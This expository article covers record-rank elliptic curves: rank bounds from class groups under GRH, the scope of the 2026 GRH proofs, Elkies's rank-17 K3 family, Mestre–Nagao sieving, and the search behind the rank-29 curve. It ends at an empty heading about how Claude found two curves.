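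Much less is public about curve 302. Howell's comment on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard reads "BSD + GRH certified to rank 31" and gives no value of Δ, no cap and no root number. MathWorld repeats the claim as a report from the leaderboard. If the root number is −1, any sum below 33 would be enough to justify it. The claim is plausible, and someone else could check it fairly easily, since the leaderboard lists the bad primes. For curves this large, factoring the discriminant to find those primes can be the hardest part of calculating the root number. (The later rank-32 curve is also exactly 32 under GRH and BSD, according to theHigherGeometer.)

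### Bounding the rank with class groups

Klagsbrun and colleagues avoided assuming BSD for Elkies's 2006 curve by returning to descent. They assumed GRH to make the calculation feasible.

The example curve shows where the labels come from. Completing the square turns its equation into

(y + ½)² = x³ + x² − 2x + ¼

Let θ be a root of the right-hand side. The numbers a + bθ + cθ² with rational a, b and c form a cubic field K, in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The label of a point (x, y) is x − θ, where two labels count as the same if one is the other times a square in K. Doubles always get a square. The point (3, 5) is twice (0, 0), for instance, and

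3 − θ = (2θ² + 2θ − 2)²

An upper bound on the number of possible labels gives an upper bound on the rank. Multiplying x − θ by the corresponding expressions for the other two roots gives (y + ½)², a square. Because of this, each prime ideal in the factorisation of x − θ appears to an even power, except possibly at a few bad primes. Prime ideals replace prime numbers in fields where ordinary factorisation into primes is not unique.

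Suppose x − θ factors as the square of an ideal. If that ideal is principal, meaning that it consists of the multiples of a single number, then the label is a unit of K, an algebraic integer whose reciprocal is also an algebraic integer. Otherwise, the ideal represents an element of order 2 in the class group of K, the finite group that measures how far factorisation in K is from being unique.

Armand Brumer and Kenneth Kramer turned this into a bound for curves with no point of order 2:

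rank ≤ g + u + n

Here g is the number of independent elements of order 2 in the class group. The term u comes from the units, and is 2 if the discriminant of the curve is positive and 1 if it is negative. The term n comes from the bad primes.

For the example curve, u = 2 and n = 0. By a theorem of Hermann Minkowski, every element of this field's class group contains an ideal of norm (a measure of its size) at most 8. All ideals in the field with norm at most 8 are principal, so g = 0 and the rank is at most 2. The curve has two independent points, which proves that the rank is exactly 2 without assuming any conjecture.

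On Elkies's curve, u is again 2. The primes 5, 7, 11 and 13 each add 1 to n, and the prime 3 adds 2. Since 28 points are known, g must be at least 20. To prove that the rank is 28, Klagsbrun and colleagues had to show that g is no larger than 20.

Minkowski's theorem would require checking ideals of norm up to about 10⁶⁸, which is impractical. Under GRH, by a theorem of Eric Bach, the prime ideals of norm below 12(log d)² generate the whole class group, where d is the discriminant of the field. Here that bound is 1,202,639, and 93,121 prime ideals were enough to generate the group.

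The next step was to find relations between those ideals. Klagsbrun and colleagues searched for numbers in K that factor completely into prime ideals from the list. Each one shows that a certain product of ideals is principal. The search took about 14.5 days of processor time and found 133,637 relations, to which they added 15,518 that come from ordinary primes. After some repairs to the resulting table, linear algebra modulo 2 left 20 independent possibilities, so g is exactly 20 and

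28 ≤ rank ≤ 20 + 2 + 6 = 28

The same method gave exact ranks for the rank-27 curve and for the record curves of rank 20 to 24. The calculations don't use the L-function of any elliptic curve, so their agreement with the analytic bounds is further evidence for BSD on curves of very high rank.

Elkies has reported a similar result for the other curve of rank at least 30, which he found with Klagsbrun in September 2025. According to MathWorld, its rank is exactly 30, assuming GRH for number fields but not BSD. The Simons Collaboration gives the rank of the 2024 curve as exactly 29, also assuming GRH. The leaderboard entries for curves 273 and 302 don't mention a class-group calculation.

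### Exact ranks without conjectures

MathWorld gives 20 as the largest rank that anyone has determined exactly without unproved assumptions. The curve, from Elkies and Klagsbrun's *New rank records for elliptic curves having rational torsion* (2020), has a rational point of order 2. This makes descent much easier because the cubic has a rational root, so the labels can be whole numbers and nobody has to calculate the class group of a cubic field.

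Extra structure other than points of finite order can also help. *Rank of an elliptic curve and 3-rank of a quadratic field* proves that a curve of the form y² = x³ + k has rank exactly 16 by relating the question to class groups of quadratic fields, which are easier to handle. The paper also cautions that in any descent the Selmer bound can be larger than the rank, although this is rare for record curves.

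Curves 273 and 302 don't have this advantage. Curve 302 has trivial torsion, so its cubic has no rational root, and any descent requires computations in a cubic field.

### What the November 2026 proofs cover

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced the proof of GRH found with Claude. The exact ranks still depend on two assumptions. One of them is a form of GRH, but the name covers several different statements, and the proof does not establish the one needed here.

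Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the result as GRH for Dirichlet L-functions, and reports that two independent programs accepted the Lean proof. A Dirichlet L-function has the form

L(s, χ) = Σ χ(n)/nˢ

where the values χ(n) repeat with a fixed period. Bober's method needs GRH for L(s, E), which is not a function of this kind. No proof is known for the L-functions of curves 273 and 302. Even if there were one, Bober's method would still need BSD to pass from the order of vanishing to the rank.

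The class-group method needs a different hypothesis, the Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions, which are the counterparts of the Riemann zeta function for number fields. Cook (2026), in *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this the "Extended Riemann Hypothesis". Klagsbrun and colleagues call it GRH too. They need it for certain quadratic extensions of K, which are fields made by adjoining a square root to K. The proof of 20 November does not cover these fields either, because their zeta functions are not products of Dirichlet L-functions.

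Nine days later, however, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended the method of Alpöge and Claude. A field is totally real if it comes from a polynomial whose roots are all real. The proof relies on three theorems from the literature, and a computer has checked the rest in Lean.

This seems to show that Elkies's 2006 curve has rank exactly 28. Its discriminant is positive, so its cubic field and the extensions that matter for the class group are totally real. The hypothesis that Klagsbrun and colleagues assumed is therefore now a theorem in the cases they needed. The rank-30 curve that Elkies and Klagsbrun found in 2025 also has positive discriminant, so by the same reasoning its rank would be exactly 30, provided that Elkies's calculation needs GRH only for the same kind of extension. These are inferences from the published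 theorems. Neither Axiom Math's abstract nor MathWorld mentions them, and MathWorld's figure is still 20.

Of the two curves found with Claude, the new theorem applies only to curve 302, which has a positive discriminant. A class-group calculation could now prove that its rank is exactly 31 without any conjecture, if the bound turns out to be sharp. The theorem does not apply to curve 273 because its discriminant is negative, so its cubic has only one real root.

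A theorem weaker than GRH covers every number field. *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) proves that these functions have no zeros with real part greater than 1 − 1/6000, and Axiom Math cites a later improvement to 31/32. GRH would give 1/2. With a limit of 1 − δ, computing a class group means checking prime ideals of norm up to roughly (log d)¹ᐟᵟ. This is the square of the logarithm under GRH, as in Bach's theorem, but the 32nd power when the limit is 31/32. For a field the size of the one from Elkies's 2006 curve, the 32nd power is about 10⁸⁰, which is worse than the 10⁶⁸ that Minkowski's theorem gives without any hypothesis.

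## Building a family of curves that already has many points

Trying equations at random does not work, because high rank is very rare among curves small enough to list. *Rank speculation* (Elkies, 2020) cites a database of 3,064,705 elliptic curves with conductor up to 500,000, of which 8,899 have rank 3 and one has rank 4. Larger curves can have higher rank, but there are far too many to check one by one.

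Searchers therefore begin with a family of curves designed to have many points. The family's equation contains a parameter t, and formulas in t give points on every curve in the family. Searchers can then look for values of t whose curves have still more points.

### A small family

It is easy to make a curve pass through chosen points, because each point gives a linear equation for the coefficients. For example, suppose that y² = x³ + Ax + B must contain (0, 1) and (t, 1). The first point requires B = 1, and the second then requires A = −t². The result is the family

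y² = x³ − t²x + 1

There is also a third point that was not part of the design. At (−1, t), both sides equal t².

How many of the three points are independent depends on t:

| t | Curve | Relations among the three points | Independent points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y² = x³ + 1 | all three are torsion points | 0 |
| 1 | y² = x³ − x + 1 | (0, 1) = −3(1, 1) and (−1, 1) = 2(1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | y² = x³ − 4x + 1 | (0, 1) + (−1, 2) = (2, 1) | 2 |
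| 3 | y² = x³ − 9x + 1 | (3, 1) = 2(−1, 3) | 2 |
| 4 | y² = x³ − 16x + 1 | none | 3 |

The exact test with remainders proves the last row, using the primes 5, 7 and 23. If the formulas (0, 1), (t, 1) and (−1, t) satisfied a relation for every t, that relation would also hold at t = 4, where the points satisfy none. The three points are therefore independent as formulas, so the family has rank at least 3 over ℚ(t), the field of fractions whose numerators and denominators are polynomials in t.

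Joseph Silverman proved in 1983 that points independent as formulas stay independent on the curve for all but finitely many rational values of t. (The theorem excludes families in which every value of t gives essentially the same curve.) The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the table are among the exceptions. Elkies and Klagsbrun point out that a searcher gets r independent points on each of the other curves without having to search for them, where r is the rank of the family.

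### From three points to fourteen

A curve whose equation has more coefficients can be made to pass through more chosen points. A curve in general Weierstrass form has five coefficients, so it can be made to pass through five points. A general cubic curve in the plane has ten coefficients, but multiplying them all by the same number does not change the curve, so nine points determine it.

Going further takes special constructions. André Néron found families of rank up to 10 in 1952. Mestre reached 11 in 1991 with an algebraic identity that Elkies (2007), in *Three lectures on elliptic surfaces and curves of high rank*, explains as follows. Choose twelve numbers x₁, …, x₁₂ and try to write

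(X − x₁)(X − x₂)…(X − x₁₂) = R³ + A₂R + A₃

where R, A₂ and A₃ are polynomials in X of degree 4, at most 2 and at most 3. The left side is zero when X is one of the twelve numbers. This means that the twelve points (xᵢ, R(xᵢ)) all lie on the cubic curve Y³ + A₂(X)Y + A₃(X) = 0. One of them has to serve as the zero for addition, which leaves eleven. The identity is possible only if the twelve numbers satisfy a certain equation of degree 5, and Mestre found a family of solutions that keeps the eleven points independent.

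Mestre soon found a family of rank 12, Nagao found one of rank 13 in 1994, and Mestre and Kihara found families of rank 14 in 2000–2001. But the individual record curves of rank 15 to 24 all came from the rank-11 family, because its simpler coefficients and larger number of parameters gave searchers more small curves to try.

### Slicing a surface

Elkies got beyond 14 by returning to Néron's geometric approach. If t is a third coordinate alongside x and y, then y² = x³ − t²x + 1 describes a surface, and fixing t gives one elliptic curve on it. This division of the surface into curves is called an elliptic fibration, and the curves are its fibres. A point given by formulas in t traces a curve on the surface that meets each fibre once.

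The degrees of the polynomials in

y² = x³ + A(t)x + B(t)

determine what kind of surface it is. If A has degree at most 4 and B at most 6, as in the small family, the surface is of a relatively simple type called rational, and the family's rank is at most 8. The next type allows degrees up to 8 and 12 and gives a K3 surface. Formally, a K3 surface is a smooth algebraic surface with trivial canonical class and H¹(𝒪) = 0. One example is the surface defined by X⁴ + Y⁴ = Z⁴ + T⁴ in projective space.

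Elkies's lectures suggest that K3 surfaces are useful here because they are the last type in this sequence that can have more than one elliptic fibration, so one surface may provide many families. Elkies could start with a fibration that was easy to compute and move through related ones until he reached one of high rank. The 2024 record curve came from a second rank-17 fibration of the same K3 surface. Elkies and Klagsbrun found that fibration by accident, according to Quanta Magazine.

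### Why K3 families stop at rank 17

Counting coefficients gives an upper limit of 18 for the rank. A polynomial A of degree 8 has 9 coefficients and a polynomial B of degree 12 has 13, which makes 22 in total. Three of these are redundant because replacing t by (at + b)/(ct + d) doesn't change the family, and one more is redundant because x and y can be rescaled, which leaves 18 free parameters.

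Now suppose the family must contain a point whose x-coordinate is a polynomial of degree 4 and whose y-coordinate is a polynomial of degree 6. The point adds 5 + 7 = 12 coefficients. Substituting it into the equation gives polynomials of degree 12 on both sides, and all 13 of their coefficients must match. Each point therefore removes one free parameter, and none should remain after 18 points. Elkies notes that over the complex numbers this rough count is a theorem.

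A rank of 18 is impossible over the rational numbers. The proof counts independent curves on a K3 surface. Up to a suitable equivalence, there are at most 20, and the number of them is called the Picard number. Any elliptic fibration uses two, the fibre and the curve traced by the point O. Each of the rest comes either from an independent point of the family or from a fibre that breaks into several pieces. *Joint quadratic base changes of elliptic surfaces* (2026) gives an example of a family with a point of order 4. Four of its fibres break into four pieces and use three curves each, and two break into two pieces and use one each. The rank is therefore at most 20 − 2 − 4·3 − 2 = 4, and Elkies found four independent points, which attain this bound.

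A family of rank 18 would need Picard number 20 and no broken fibres, and all the curves would have to be defined over the rationals. Such surfaces have only 13 possible discriminants, from −3 to −163, as Elkies recalls in *The 167889 even lattices of rank 18 and discriminant 163*. The discriminant comes from a table of intersection numbers between the curves, and even 163 is too small for rank 18. An 18-dimensional lattice with the required properties would give a denser sphere packing than any known in that dimension. Known bounds on sphere packing did not rule out such a lattice, so Elkies had to rule it out another way. The June 2026 paper lists all 167,889 elliptic fibrations of the surface with discriminant −163, and none has rank above 11.

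For rank 17 it is enough to have Picard number 19. Surfaces of this kind come in one-parameter families, and each family corresponds to the points of another curve. Elkies first tried classical modular curves, where the best known rational point led to rank 15. A Shimura curve, which is a relative of these modular curves, did better:

v² = 16s⁶ − 19s⁴ + 88s² − 48

At s = 2 the right side is 1024 = 32², so (2, 32) is a rational point, but its surface is one of the special ones with Picard number 20. The only suitable rational point that Elkies found on this curve, up to changes of sign, has s = 14/13 and v = 16064/2197. It gives a K3 surface with a fibration of rank 17.

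### The equation and its seventeen points

Elkies (2026), in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell–Weil rank 17 I*, finally prints the equation, twenty years after announcing the surface. It has the form

y² = x³ − 27S(t)x + (27/4)T(t)

where S is a polynomial of degree 8 and T a polynomial of degree 12, both with whole-number coefficients. The first coefficient of S has 24 digits and that of T has 37. In total the coefficients have about 800 digits, and the x-coordinates of the seventeen points take more than 1,200 more. All seventeen are polynomials in t, of degree at most 4 for x and 6 for y, as in the count above.

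The proof that they are independent uses the same table of height pairings as for an individual curve, but the entries are easier to calculate. Over ℚ(t), the degree of the numerator and denominator replaces the number of digits. On this surface no fibre breaks up, and each of the seventeen points has height exactly 4. The pairing of two different points P and P′ is

⟨P, P′⟩ = 2 − (number of values of t at which P and P′ coincide)

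where the count includes complex values, t = ∞ and multiplicity. For example, Elkies chose the first point so that it coincides with each of the next fifteen at four values of t, which makes those fifteen pairings −2.

Every entry in the 17 × 17 table is therefore a whole number, so there are no rounding errors. The determinant is 948, which is not zero, so the family has rank 17.

The value 948 is also a good check that this is the intended surface. The Shimura curve has level 474 = 6 × 79, and in theory the discriminant should be twice the level, or 948. The agreement means that the seventeen points generate all the points of the family, because if they generated only one in every m of them, the determinant would be 948m².

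### The fibre at t = −9529/5471

Recovering the 2006 curve from the family takes one substitution. Completing the square and the cube in any Weierstrass equation puts it in the form

y² = x³ − 27c₄x − 54c₆

where c₄ and c₆ are whole numbers computed from the five coefficients. For the 2006 curve, whose equation Klagsbrun and colleagues give in full, c₄ is about 9.632526 × 10⁵⁶ and c₆ is about −2.979211 × 10⁸⁵.

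On the other side, putting t = −9529/5471 into S and T gives fractions with denominators 5471⁸ and 5471¹². We can clear both at once by multiplying x by 5471⁴ and y by 5471⁶. The results are

5471⁸ S(t) ≈ 9.632526 × 10⁵⁶
5471¹² T(t) ≈ 2.383369 × 10⁸⁶

The first number is c₄ and the second is −8c₆. Since (27/4) × (−8c₆) = −54c₆, the two equations match.

The formulas provide seventeen independent points on this curve, and Elkies found the other eleven by searching. Three more fibres also beat the earlier record of 24:

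| t | Rank at least | Date found |
|---|---|---|
| −2/377 | 25 | 21 April 2006 |
| −308/251 | 26 | 25 April 2006 |
| 2456/135 | 27 | 1 May 2006 |
| −9529/5471 | 28 | 1 May 2006 |

Elkies announced only the rank 28 curve at the time. He supplied the curves of rank 25 and 26 in January 2021, when Sutherland asked about gaps in the list of known ranks. As far as Elkies knows, every curve of rank above 24 found before the summer of 2026 came from this K3 surface. He checked that curves 273 and 302, the two found with Claude, do not belong to this fibration.

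### Adding an eighteenth and a nineteenth point

A family can gain a point if we keep only some of its values of t. Setting x = 2 in the small family gives

y² = 9 − 2t²

For most t the right side is not a square, but a formula gives the values of t for which it is. Substituting y = 3 − kt and cancelling gives t = 6k/(k² + 2). With k = 4, for example, t is 4/3 and y is −7/3. If we use k as the parameter, every curve has the additional point Q = (2, y). This step is called a quadratic base change, because t is now a fraction of degree 2 in k.

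The new point Q is independent of the other three. Suppose that some relation n₁P₁ + n₂P₂ + n₃P₃ + cQ = O held for every k. The two square roots ±y correspond to the same t, so switching between them turns Q into −Q and doesn't change P₁, P₂ or P₃. The relation must therefore also hold with −c in place of c, and subtracting the two relations gives 2cQ = O. At k = 1, Q is the point (2, 1) on the curve with t = 2, where it has infinite order, so c = 0. Since P₁, P₂ and P₃ are already known to be independent, the other coefficients are also 0.

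For the K3 surface, one of the simplest base changes in Elkies's 2026 paper requires

4225t² + 38636t + 289444

to be the square of a rational number u. Since 4225 = 65², we can write u = 65t + m, and the t² terms cancel to leave

t = (m² − 289444)/(38636 − 130m)

Every rational m, except the one that makes the denominator zero, now gives a value of t at which an eighteenth point becomes rational. Its coordinates are formulas in t and u. The two signs of u give two versions of this point, which need not be negatives of each other. Their difference does change sign when u does, so the earlier argument works with the difference in place of the point. Elkies counts 39,120 base changes of this kind, each giving a family of rank at least 18.

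Combining two of them gives a nineteenth point. The second base change in Elkies's example requires

54756t² − 3269604t + 22473889

to be a square too. The values of t that satisfy both conditions no longer have a formula with a free rational parameter. They correspond to the rational points of yet another elliptic curve,

y² = x³ + 1029367969x² − 42900734074705920x

which has rank 4 and therefore infinitely many points. This proves that infinitely many elliptic curves have rank at least 19. It does not give a family of rank 19 over ℚ(t), and although there are millions of such pairs, Elkies found none that does. As far as he knows, 18 is still the highest rank of any family over ℚ(t), and 19 is still the highest rank that infinitely many curves are known to reach.

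Base change leaves far fewer curves to try. Suppose the numerator and denominator of t are at most H. According to *Rank speculation*, the original family has about H² values of t to try, one base change leaves about H, and two leave only a power of log H. That power is 2 when the second elliptic curve has rank 4. If H is a million, the three counts are roughly a trillion, a million and two hundred, ignoring constant factors.

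The remaining curves are also not new, because a base change only selects fibres of the original family that have an extra point, and a complete search of that family up to H would include them. Base changes are valuable for proving theorems about infinitely many curves, but a search for one exceptional curve usually does better by trying more values of t in the original family.

### Twenty years without a published equation

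Elkies described the surface in 2006 and 2007 but did not print its equation. He expected that other mathematicians could reconstruct it from the published theory as a difficult exercise. They could check their answer against the known curve of rank 28 from 2006. Each elliptic curve has a number called its j-invariant, which does not change when the equation is rewritten. Setting the j-invariant of the reconstructed family equal to that of the rank-28 curve gives a polynomial equation in t. If the family is correct, −9529/5471 or its equivalent in another coordinate will be a solution.

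Finding the coefficients is much harder than checking them. The seventeen points lead to a system of polynomial equations with too many unknowns to solve directly. The method in Elkies's lectures begins modulo a small prime p, where a computer can try all the possibilities for a simpler fibration. A version of Newton's method then extends the solution from modulo p to modulo p², p⁴ and so on, doubling the number of known base-p digits each time. Once there are enough digits, the computer can recognise the exact fractions and check them by substitution. For surfaces with Picard number 19, the calculation must also first recover the curve that parametrizes them and then find the right point on it. The last stage transforms the simpler fibration, in several steps, into the one of rank 17.

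To Elkies's surprise, nobody seems to have solved the puzzle until August 2026, when the mathematician Michael Rubinstein e-mailed him an equation. Rubinstein reported using both Claude and xAI's model Grok, and had located the curves of rank 28 and 27 among the fibres. Elkies dates the e-mail to the day before the rank-30 curve appeared on the leaderboard, so about 19 August.

Rubinstein does not seem to have published an account of the reconstruction, and Elkies cites only the e-mail, so it is unclear which steps the two models carried out, how much Rubinstein guided them, or whether they followed the route in the 2007 lectures. The reconstructed family is easier to assess, because a wrong family would be very unlikely to contain both curves.

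Elkies's own paper is dated 25 August, six days later. He says that news of Rubinstein's work and of the rank-30 curve prompted him to write it, but that he used no AI for the text or the calculations. Most of the work dates from 2006. The main addition is a more compact way of listing the seventeen points. A second paper is to explain how he computed the surface. He prints the long polynomials in the syntax of the computer algebra system PARI/GP so that readers can copy them into a program or an AI session.

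## Sifting the family and finding the extra points

Elkies's K3 family supplies seventeen independent points for almost every value of t, so a record curve needs about a dozen more. Very few values of t give that many, and looking for points on even one curve is slow. Searchers therefore compute a quick score for every t and look for points only on the highest-scoring curves.

### A score from point counts

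The score measures the surplus of points modulo small primes. If Nₚ(t) is the number of points modulo p on the curve with parameter t, Elkies and Klagsbrun use

S(t, B) = Σ log(Nₚ(t)/p)

where the sum runs over the primes p below B at which the curve stays smooth. Each term is minus the logarithm of a factor p/Nₚ of the L-function at s = 1. A high score therefore means that the partial product is close to zero, as BSD would suggest for a curve of high rank. In its original form, the conjecture predicts that the product of the fractions Nₚ/p grows like a constant times (log B)ʳ for a curve of rank r.

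Mestre used a score of this type to find the first curves of rank 12, and Nagao seems to have been the first to apply one to a family. One of Nagao's versions sums (2 − aₚ) log p / Nₚ, and another sums −aₚ log p and divides the total by B. *Murmurations of Mestre-Nagao sums* (2024) uses the name "Mestre–Nagao sum" for all of these scores. It also mentions a neural network that Matija Kazalicki and Domagoj Vlah trained to classify curves by rank from the same aₚ and the conductor.

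Here are the first four primes for the example curve, which has rank 2, and for a curve of rank 0:

| Curve | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 5 | p = 7 | Sum of log(Nₚ/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y² + y = x³ + x² − 2x (rank 2) | 5 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 2.82 |
| y² + y = x³ − x² (rank 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1.78 |

The curve with the higher rank has the higher score, but the rank-0 curve also has a surplus of points at 2, 3 and 7, because its five torsion points force each count to be a multiple of 5. The two curves differ more clearly at p = 13, where the expected number of points is 14. The higher-rank curve has 17 and the rank-0 curve has 10.

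Four primes prove nothing about the rank. To see this, add 210 to the right side of the second equation:

y² + y = x³ − x² + 210

Since 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, the remainders modulo these four primes don't change, and the new curve also has 5, 5, 5 and 10 points. But it contains the point (0, 14), because 14² + 14 = 210. The curve has 5 points modulo 3, so any torsion point other than O would have order 5. If (0, 14) were a torsion point, four times it would therefore be its mirror image, which also has x-coordinate 0. The actual x-coordinate of four times (0, 14) is −840/841, so the point has infinite order and the rank is at least 1.

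The same trick works for a longer list of primes, so a high score can only tell a searcher where to look.

### Scoring trillions of curves

The count Nₚ(t) depends only on the remainder of t modulo p. This means that a computer can count points once for each remainder and reuse the answer for every t. In the small family y² = x³ − t²x + 1, for example, the counts modulo 5 for t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 are 6, 8, 9, 9 and 8, after which they repeat. Adding the contributions of 5 and 11 gives these scores:

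| t | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points modulo 5 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Points modulo 11 | 16 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Score so far | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

For a fraction t = a/b, the division takes place modulo p. Building the tables for the 6,542 primes below B = 2¹⁶ takes about 200 million point counts, however many values of t the search covers.

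Looking up thousands of table entries for each t would still be slow. Elkies's sieve, which Klagsbrun later made much faster, avoids most of the lookups. The program fixes the denominator b and sets up a row of counters, one for each numerator a in some interval. For each prime p, it writes out the p logarithms in the order they occur and adds this pattern repeatedly along the whole row. After the last prime, each counter holds the score of its t.

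Elkies and Klagsbrun multiply the logarithms by 1,024 and round them to whole numbers, so that each score fits into 16 bits and the processor can add sixteen of them in one instruction. On a single processor thread, scoring 2²⁰ values of t (about a million) took 3.2 seconds with B = 2¹⁶ and 0.19 seconds with B = 2¹³. At those speeds, ten trillion values would take about a year with B = 2¹⁶ and about three weeks with B = 2¹³.

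The search then narrows in stages. First, Elkies and Klagsbrun set B between 2¹³ and 2¹⁶ and choose a cut-off that keeps roughly one value in a thousand. They then double B, recalculate the scores of the remaining curves, discard the curves with low scores, and repeat until B reaches 2¹⁸. These later stages use individual lookups, which is practical only because so few curves remain.

The first cut-off matters most. If it is too low, the slow lookups take up most of the running time, and if it is too high, the search may discard a record curve. Earlier searchers had mostly used primes below 1,000, so even 2¹³ was a cautious choice. But Elkies and Klagsbrun picked their cut-offs by experiment and suspected that these were far from optimal.

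### Finding points on the surviving curves

Searching for points directly, by testing one x-coordinate after another to see whether y is rational, would take far too long on a record curve. In the simplest set of 28 independent points that Elkies could find on his 2006 curve, the x-coordinates are 28-digit whole numbers. A computer testing a billion whole numbers a second would need about 300 billion years to test 10²⁸ of them.

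It is better to search for a smaller number from which the point can be computed. A line through a known point provides one. On the example curve, the line y = mx passes through (0, 0), and its other two intersections with the curve satisfy

x² + (1 − m²)x − (m + 2) = 0

For rational m, the solutions are rational exactly when the discriminant of this quadratic is a square:

w² = m⁴ − 2m² + 4m + 9

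Trying m = −7/6 gives w = 67/36, and the line meets the curve at x = 10/9 and x = −3/4. The search is now for values of m instead of x.

On a curve from the K3 family, the line can pass through any combination K of the seventeen known points. After a change of variable, the resulting equation has much smaller coefficients than the curve itself. The size of m then depends mainly on how far the new point is from −K/2, the position halfway between O and −K in the geometry that canonical height defines. A point with very long coordinates can therefore correspond to a short m if it is close to one of these positions.

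The seventeen points give 2¹⁷, or 131,072, essentially different choices of K. Elkies tried some of the "deepest holes", the halfway positions farthest from all the known combinations. For each, he used ratpoints, a program by Colin Stahlke and Michael Stoll, which sieves out values of m that cannot work. Canonical heights then showed how many of the points he had collected were independent.

Elkies calls this a "fake 2-descent" because a real descent produces equations of the same kind, called 2-coverings. Each label that passes the descent's tests has its own covering, and a rational point on the covering gives a point on the elliptic curve with roughly four times as many digits. The upper bound from a real descent can also eliminate a candidate before the search for points, but descent was too slow for the torsion-free curves of the 2006 search.

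In their 2020 searches for curves with torsion, Elkies and Klagsbrun could usually run the descent first. For curves with a point of order 2, the descent's upper bound equaled the exact rank whenever it reached the old record. For curves with a point of order 3, a full 2-descent was infeasible, so they began with the coverings from the family's own points, and each new point gave them more coverings to search. This worked better than they expected, probably because the curves had many points of low height.

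### What the 2020 searches covered

These searches, the best documented large ones of this kind, looked for the highest rank among curves with a given torsion group. The table counts pairs (a, b) in the published ranges for t = a/b, including fractions not in lowest terms. The computing times come from the slides of a talk, *New rank records for elliptic curves with rational torsion* (Elkies and Klagsbrun, 2020). A core-year is one processor core running for a year.

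| Torsion points, including O | Pairs (a, b), in trillions | Core-years | Highest rank found | Curves of that rank | Previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | over 40 | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 3 | 114 | over 40 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| 4 | 70 | about 12 | 13 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 72,000 | several hundred | 8 | 151 | 8 |
| 6 | 4,500 | almost 40 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.5 | – | 6 | 1 | 5 |

No search beat the previous record by more than one, and the longest search didn't beat it at all. The quality of the family mattered as much as the number of curves. For torsion groups of order 4, Elkies and Klagsbrun searched two fibrations of the same K3 surface, both with rank 4, over the same range of t. One produced 76 curves of rank 12 and three of rank 13, while the other produced 32 of rank 12 and none of rank 13.

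### How a search misses a record curve

A curve of low rank can have a high score, as the torsion example suggests. Such a curve wastes time on descent and point searches but cannot create a false record. Discarding a curve of high rank because its score is low is worse, because nobody finds out that it was missed. Elkies and Klagsbrun wanted a formula for the probability that a curve with a given score has at least a given rank, which would have let them work out how much they were missing, but they did not have one.

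The score also ignores primes of bad reduction, even though known curves of high rank tend to have many small primes where the bad reduction is split multiplicative. Elkies and Klagsbrun gave a curve a fixed bonus for each such prime. They call this "clearly a hack", but it worked reasonably well.

Scores become less reliable as the numerator and denominator of t grow. Larger values usually mean a larger conductor, and the partial product then needs more primes before it is a useful guide to the rank. Increasing B can help, but it takes a lot of computation. Going from 2¹³ to 2¹⁸ raises the number of primes from 1,028 to 23,000 but multiplies log B by only 1.4.

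Elkies and Klagsbrun met this problem in a family with a torsion group of order 6. They found relatively many rank-8 curves with small t, but none once the numerator or denominator of t passed about 12,000. They could not tell whether such curves had become rare or the score had stopped detecting them.

Even when the score picks out the right curve, one of its points may be too large to find. This nearly happened with the record curve that has seven torsion points. Five of its six independent points have canonical heights between 15 and 20, but the sixth has height at least 42, however one chooses it. Its x-coordinate has a 34-digit numerator and the denominator 79519². Without that point, the curve would only have tied the old rank record of 5. Elkies and Klagsbrun had good reason to keep looking because descent had already suggested that the rank was 6. Without that evidence, it is hard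 to know when to give up on a curve.

Finally, a good value of t may lie outside the range. Which curves fall within the range depends on the coordinate used to write the family's equation. In one search for curves with a point of order 2, Elkies and Klagsbrun replaced t by (2 − t)/(t − 6), which brought a different set of curves within their limits. They also allowed larger numerators than denominators in some ranges, or the reverse, when this kept the curves' coefficients smaller. They reasoned that curves with smaller coefficients were the sensible place to look, though they had no firm theory linking coefficient size to high rank.

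### From 28 to 29

Klagsbrun proposed a joint search to Elkies at a conference in 2019. He offered computing power and fast code, and in return asked Elkies to "show me your secrets", as he told Quanta Magazine. They started with the family that had produced the curve of rank 28. Elkies had sifted millions of its members in 2006, whereas Klagsbrun's program could handle tens of trillions. They found many unusual curves, but none of rank 29.

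The four best curves from 2006, of rank 25 to 28, all have values of t whose numerator and denominator are below 10,000. A search of tens of trillions of values would reach numerators and denominators of several million, if the limits on the two are about equal. This much larger search may have failed because the family has no better curve in that range, or because the score or the point search missed one. The published accounts do not show which explanation is correct.

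The pair returned to the problem about four years later. Their K3 surface has hundreds of elliptic fibrations, most of which seemed unlikely to help, but they happened upon a second one of rank 17. They then followed the usual procedure. According to the Simons Collaboration, they sieved the new family for promising values of t, then searched each candidate curve for points outside the group generated by the family's 17 independent points. On one curve they found 12 more independent points, for a total of 29.

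### Why the record stood for eighteen years

One reason is that the early searches were small. According to the slides from 2020, all of Elkies's previous rank records together, including the curve of rank 28, took less than half a core-year of computing. The slides describe the extra computing power as "decisive" for the new torsion records, except possibly for the group of order 7. A sieve over trillions of curves would have been a much bigger undertaking in 2006, and there was little sign that anyone had attempted one on this surface before 2019.

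Few other people could have tried, because without the unpublished equation of Elkies's family they had to use families of rank 14 or less and find at least fifteen extra points to reach rank 29. The pandemic probably delayed the work too. Elkies and Klagsbrun gave their 2020 talk online and planned to resume the work when life was closer to normal.

But breaking the record required the second fibration as well as computing power, since the huge search of the old family failed. That fibration belongs to the surface Elkies had used in 2006, so someone could in principle have searched it years earlier. The long gap is therefore better evidence of how few people were searching, and in how few families, than of how rare curves of rank 29 are. Klagsbrun drew no firm conclusion. He thought the new curve might be a reason for hope, but added, "boy, it took a lot of work to find this one."

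## What is known of how Claude found the two curves

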